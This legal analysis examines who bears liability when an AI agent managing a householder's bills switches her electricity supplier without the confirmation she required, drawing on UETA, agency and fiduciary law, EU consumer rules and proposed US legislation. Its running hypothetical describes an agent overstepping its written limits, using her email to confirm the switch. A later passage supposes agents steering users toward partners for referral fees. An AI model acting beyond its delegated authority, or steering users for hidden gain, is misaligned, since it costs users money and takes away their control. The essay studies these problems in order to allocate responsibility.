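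The main relevant statute is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model law that almost every US state has adopted. It defines an "electronic agent" as any program that acts without a person reviewing each step. Two such programs can form a contract even if no human knew about it. The federal E-SIGN Act also upholds contracts that electronic agents make, if the program's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind. Neither statute sets out how to decide whether an action is attributable to a program's owner when the program has gone beyond the owner's written limits.

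Treating the agent as a tool could be worse for the householder than treating it like a bookkeeper. If the agent was her tool, the supplier can argue that the application was her own act, and a private limit on the tool would be no defence. If it is treated like a bookkeeper, she can reply, by analogy with agency law, that it had no authority to apply and that she did nothing to make the supplier think otherwise. The supplier might answer that she gave the agent control of her email account, which it used to confirm the application.

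The two approaches give more similar results if the supplier knew about the limit. Suppose the agent had presented a delegation token that required the householder's confirmation for any change of supplier, and the supplier's software ignored it. The supplier could not reasonably believe that the agent had authority to make the change. Under ordinary contract law, it would also struggle to enforce an application that it had reason to know was a mistake. A token that includes the householder's limits therefore protects her in court as well as at the supplier's website, whereas a shared password helps the supplier's case.

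In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could get a discount. The airline refused to pay it and suggested to a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal rejected the argument. Desai and Riedl use the case to warn against treating software as a legal person, because companies could then use it to avoid responsibility. The decision fits the view that software is a tool, but it concerned a company that had chosen the chatbot and used it to serve customers. A householder who can neither test her agent nor read its system prompt deserves more sympathy but may not have a stronger legal defence.

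### Undoing the contract

Section 10(b) of UETA, numbered 10(2) in the model text, lets an individual cancel the effect of an error she made while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, if that agent gave her no chance to prevent or correct it. She must report the error promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning what she received, and not have benefited from it. The parties cannot agree to waive this right.

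The section clearly covers a householder who visits the supplier's website herself and selects 24 months instead of 12 on a site with no page for reviewing her order. It fits the bills agent badly. The householder made no error on the supplier's site, because her own software filled in the form. If the agent clicked through a summary page, the supplier had also offered a chance to correct the application. By 31 January she has also used three weeks of electricity, which she cannot return.

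She might do better if she had made the mistake herself. Suppose the provider's app had asked her to confirm the switch, and she tapped "yes" when she meant "no" and could not take it back. She could argue that the provider's software was another person's electronic agent and that section 10(b) cancels her confirmation. It is unclear whether that would also release her from a contract with a supplier that had done nothing wrong. Still, the chance that her argument would succeed gives providers a reason to include a review step. Where the section does not apply, other law applies under UETA, including the ordinary rules on mistake.

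In Europe the householder might not need to argue about authority. EU consumer law generally gives people 14 days to withdraw from a contract they made online, without giving a reason, and this includes contracts for household electricity. The UK has a similar rule. Neither was written with AI agents in mind, but under either she could have left within the 14 days without paying the €120 charge. She might still have had to pay for the electricity she had used. She is now a week too late, unless the supplier failed to tell her about the right. If it told her in an email that only the agent read, a court would have to decide whether that counts as telling her.

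### Preventing the breach

Desai and Riedl think agency law is useful as a list of problems to solve, but they consider it a mistake to apply it directly to software. A legal agent agrees to act for the principal, which a program cannot do, and the threat of liability keeps her within her authority. For example, a human agent who conceals the principal's identity can become personally liable on the contract, so she has a reason to reveal it. Software has no such reason, but its builders can make it send the principal's identity and the limits of its authority with every request. Desai and Riedl argue this could work better than the legal rule because a program has less room to depart from its instructions.

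They also point out that online commerce already has many safeguards. They imagine Marla, a historian who asks her agent to buy anything about an obscure theory and forgets to set a maximum price. The agent finds a rare book that two sellers' pricing programs have driven up to $24 million. Her card company blocks the purchase because the price exceeds her credit limit. For smaller purchases, an alert might reach her in time, or she could dispute the payment afterwards.

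These safeguards would not have caught the change of supplier. The householder's first bill was for an ordinary amount, so a credit limit would not have stopped the payment, and disputing it would not end the contract. The supplier's software could have prevented the switch by requiring proof that she had confirmed it. That supports Desai and Riedl's general argument, but suppliers have to build the check first, and somebody still has to pay when it fails.

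### Whether liability can discipline an agent

Kolt finds agency law more helpful for identifying what can go wrong than for correcting it. The law controls human agents through incentives, monitoring and enforcement, and he explains why each works poorly on software.

A bookkeeper who signs without permission risks losing her fee, but the bills agent has no fee to lose. Programming it to value its own money would give it a private interest that could conflict with the householder's, and agency law exists to control such conflicts. Incentives might also fail to prevent the mistake, because the agent may have changed supplier without recognising that the rule about confirmation applied to the website's form, and a reward would not give it the ability to recognise this.

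Monitoring every action would take away much of the benefit of delegation. Other AI agents could do the monitoring, but they might fail in the same ways. The householder can end the agent's authority, but she cannot fine it or damage its reputation in a way that matters to it. Kolt still wants liability to be part of the solution. He cites an argument that the companies producing AI systems may care a great deal about their reputations and could train their agents accordingly.

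Cheong and colleagues are harsher, arguing that AI agents can neither fulfil a fiduciary's duties nor respond to the liability that backs them up. The case supports them on the duty of obedience, because the agent did not follow a clear instruction. On the duty of care, they point out that the law judges a broker or a surgeon by professional norms that licensing exams, court cases and insurers have built up over decades. Benchmarks rank AI models, but a court can't use them to establish what a competent bills agent would have done.

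Their point about deterrence is true of the software but matters less if a company has to pay. They accept that liability should rest with whoever is best placed to manage the risk, but when several companies are behind one agent, it is hard to prove which of them that was. An outsider usually cannot tell whether a bad switch resulted from poor testing, a known risk that someone ignored, or a deliberate trade-off to avoid a worse problem.

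A digital fiduciary makes this somewhat easier. If the enforcement log shows that no request to change supplier ever arrived, the cause was probably the open browser rather than a faulty rule. The next step is to find out who connected the browser to the agent. If it came as part of the service, the provider is the natural defendant. If the householder connected it after the provider had warned her not to, her claim is much weaker. But the log contains little evidence of why the agent used the browser, and the provider holds most of the records that might explain it.

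An established rule makes employers liable for wrongs their employees commit within the scope of their employment. Cheong and colleagues think this rule suits AI badly. Courts ask whether the conduct was a foreseeable part of the job or served the employee's personal purposes, so drunkenness on duty may fall within the job for a sailor but not for a truck driver. An AI agent has no personal life to separate from its work. That is a fair objection to copying the test, but this case is not difficult, because comparing tariffs and changing suppliers is the work the provider sold, and the agent did it without the required permission.

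They suggest other tools for cases where fault is hard to prove. A statute could impose strict liability for certain kinds of harm, so that the provider would pay even if it had been careful. It could also shift the burden of proof, requiring a provider with the relevant records to show that its software was not to blame. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive combines strict liability for defective products with presumptions that help claimants who lack technical evidence. It covers software, and member states must apply it from December 2026. But it compensates people only for injury, damaged property and lost data, so a €120 exit charge would fall outside it.

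### Objective standards and betrayed trust

Many legal rules depend on what someone intended or believed. Even actual authority depends partly on what the legal agent reasonably believed, and nobody can say with confidence what an AI agent believes. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ayres and Balkin argue that the law should judge AI agents by objective standards, such as reasonable care, or presume that they intend the foreseeable consequences of their actions. The people and organisations that design, deploy and use the software would be responsible for meeting those standards.

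This test is easy to apply to the householder's case. A reasonable bookkeeper with the same mandate would have asked before switching, so the agent's conduct fell short, whatever was happening inside the model. Desai and Riedl object to the language of intention because it encourages people to credit software with human abilities, though they accept that Ayres and Balkin's real concern is who should be responsible. The standard alone doesn't settle who is responsible, because the householder is the user of a risky agent in a dispute with the supplier but the person harmed by it in a dispute with the provider.

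Marks, who thinks fiduciary law suits AI systems better than it suited platforms, would look at the relationship between the householder and the provider. The company invited her to hand over her bills, she did, and she now depends on it. Her case has the defined purpose, delegation and vulnerability that he found missing from social networks. But a duty of loyalty guards against betrayal, so it might add little if the agent failed to ask because of an honest mistake.

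The result changes if the new supplier paid the provider €40 for the referral. Under ordinary agency law, a disloyal legal agent may have to hand over any gain as well as compensate the principal for losses. The householder could claim the €40 even if the new tariff was the cheapest available. This is the main practical advantage of fiduciary law for small conflicts of interest.

She would first have to show that the provider owed her the duty. Lange would infer that duty from how the company presented its service. Genasci Smith and colleagues doubt that American courts would impose the duty without new legislation, because agency requires the principal to control the agent's actions directly. They therefore treat agency law as a template for a new duty.

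### Losses too small to sue over

The householder at least knows about the €120. If the agent had stayed within its mandate and steered her to a supplier costing €30 a year more, she would probably never have noticed. Genasci Smith and colleagues argue that private lawsuits would not be enough, even if a statute gave users the right to sue, because such breaches are hard to see and each costs the user little.

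Suppose a provider steers 50,000 customers in this way and they lose €30 each, or €1.5 million in total. If one customer in a hundred notices, and one in ten of those sues and wins, the provider pays 50 people a total of €1,500, a thousandth of what customers lost. Few people would sue over €30 in any case, because an hour of a lawyer's time costs more.

A group action could combine the claims, but someone would first have to notice the pattern, and many American consumer contracts require customers to arbitrate disputes individually. A regulator is better placed because it can demand records from the provider and compare thousands of customers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, already has power over unfair and deceptive practices. In 2024 it acted against DoNotPay for exaggerating what its "AI lawyer" could do. But its AI cases have mostly concerned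 false advertising, and it is not yet clear when it would treat an agent's hidden bias as unfair.

### Four obligations for providers

In their August 2026 brief, Genasci Smith and colleagues propose that Congress impose a duty of loyalty on developers and deployers, with at least four obligations.

| Obligation | What it would mean for the change of supplier |
|---|---|
| Disclose business relationships that could influence the agent | The provider would have to tell the householder about the €40 referral fee |
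| Do not steer users toward the company's own products or partners in ways that materially harm their interests | The provider could not favour a worse tariff because of the fee |
| Use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless she gives informed consent to other uses | The provider could not sell her electricity records to advertisers without asking |
| Get the user's consent before certain high-stakes actions, or in sensitive areas defined by law | The provider would have to ask before switching, but only if the law covered household energy |

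If no fee was involved, only the consent obligation would address what went wrong, and it might not apply. The paper keeps that obligation narrow because a general rule requiring human approval would defeat the purpose of using an agent. It also proposes starting with healthcare and finance, so a household energy contract would probably not be covered at first.

The duty would apply only while an agent was acting within the authority a user had delegated to it. This approach comes from the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974, which makes a company a fiduciary only to the extent that it performs certain functions for a pension plan. The limit keeps the duty manageable, but the agent in this case was outside its delegated authority when it switched supplier, so a provider might argue that the duty did not apply. A well-drafted statute would need to rule out that argument.

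Since users miss so many breaches, the brief also recommends that companies report incidents to the FTC, including unauthorised actions, financial damage and serious departures from a user's instructions. More serious incidents would have shorter deadlines. Five hundred reports of the same agent signing unwanted electricity contracts would reveal a fault that no single customer could see, even if each contract seemed trivial on its own.

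### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner proposed the AI AGENT Act in June 2026. Genasci Smith and colleagues describe it as the most direct attempt yet in Congress to regulate AI agents. Providers would register with the FTC, which would keep a public list of trusted companies that met basic privacy and security standards. The bill would also prohibit conduct that benefits the "custodial user agent" to the user's detriment. If courts read that phrase to include the provider, the rule would cover a referral fee that led to a worse tariff, but it would not clearly cover a mistaken switch that brought the provider no benefit.

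Another part of the draft would address the cause of the householder's problem more directly. NIST would have to develop credentials that expire and that users can revoke, along with ways to verify an agent's identity and registration. With such a credential, the new supplier could have checked what the agent was allowed to do before accepting the application. But the draft does not require providers to adopt NIST's standard. The Stanford authors recommend making compliance a condition of registration.

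In August 2026 the bill was still a discussion draft with uncertain prospects in the Senate. State laws offer little help, since most cover narrow subjects such as deepfakes and chatbot disclosures. Colorado passed a broader AI law in 2024 but repealed it and substituted a narrower one in May 2026, before the original took effect. For now, the householder's chance of recovering the €120 from her provider depends mostly on the contract she accepted when she signed up.
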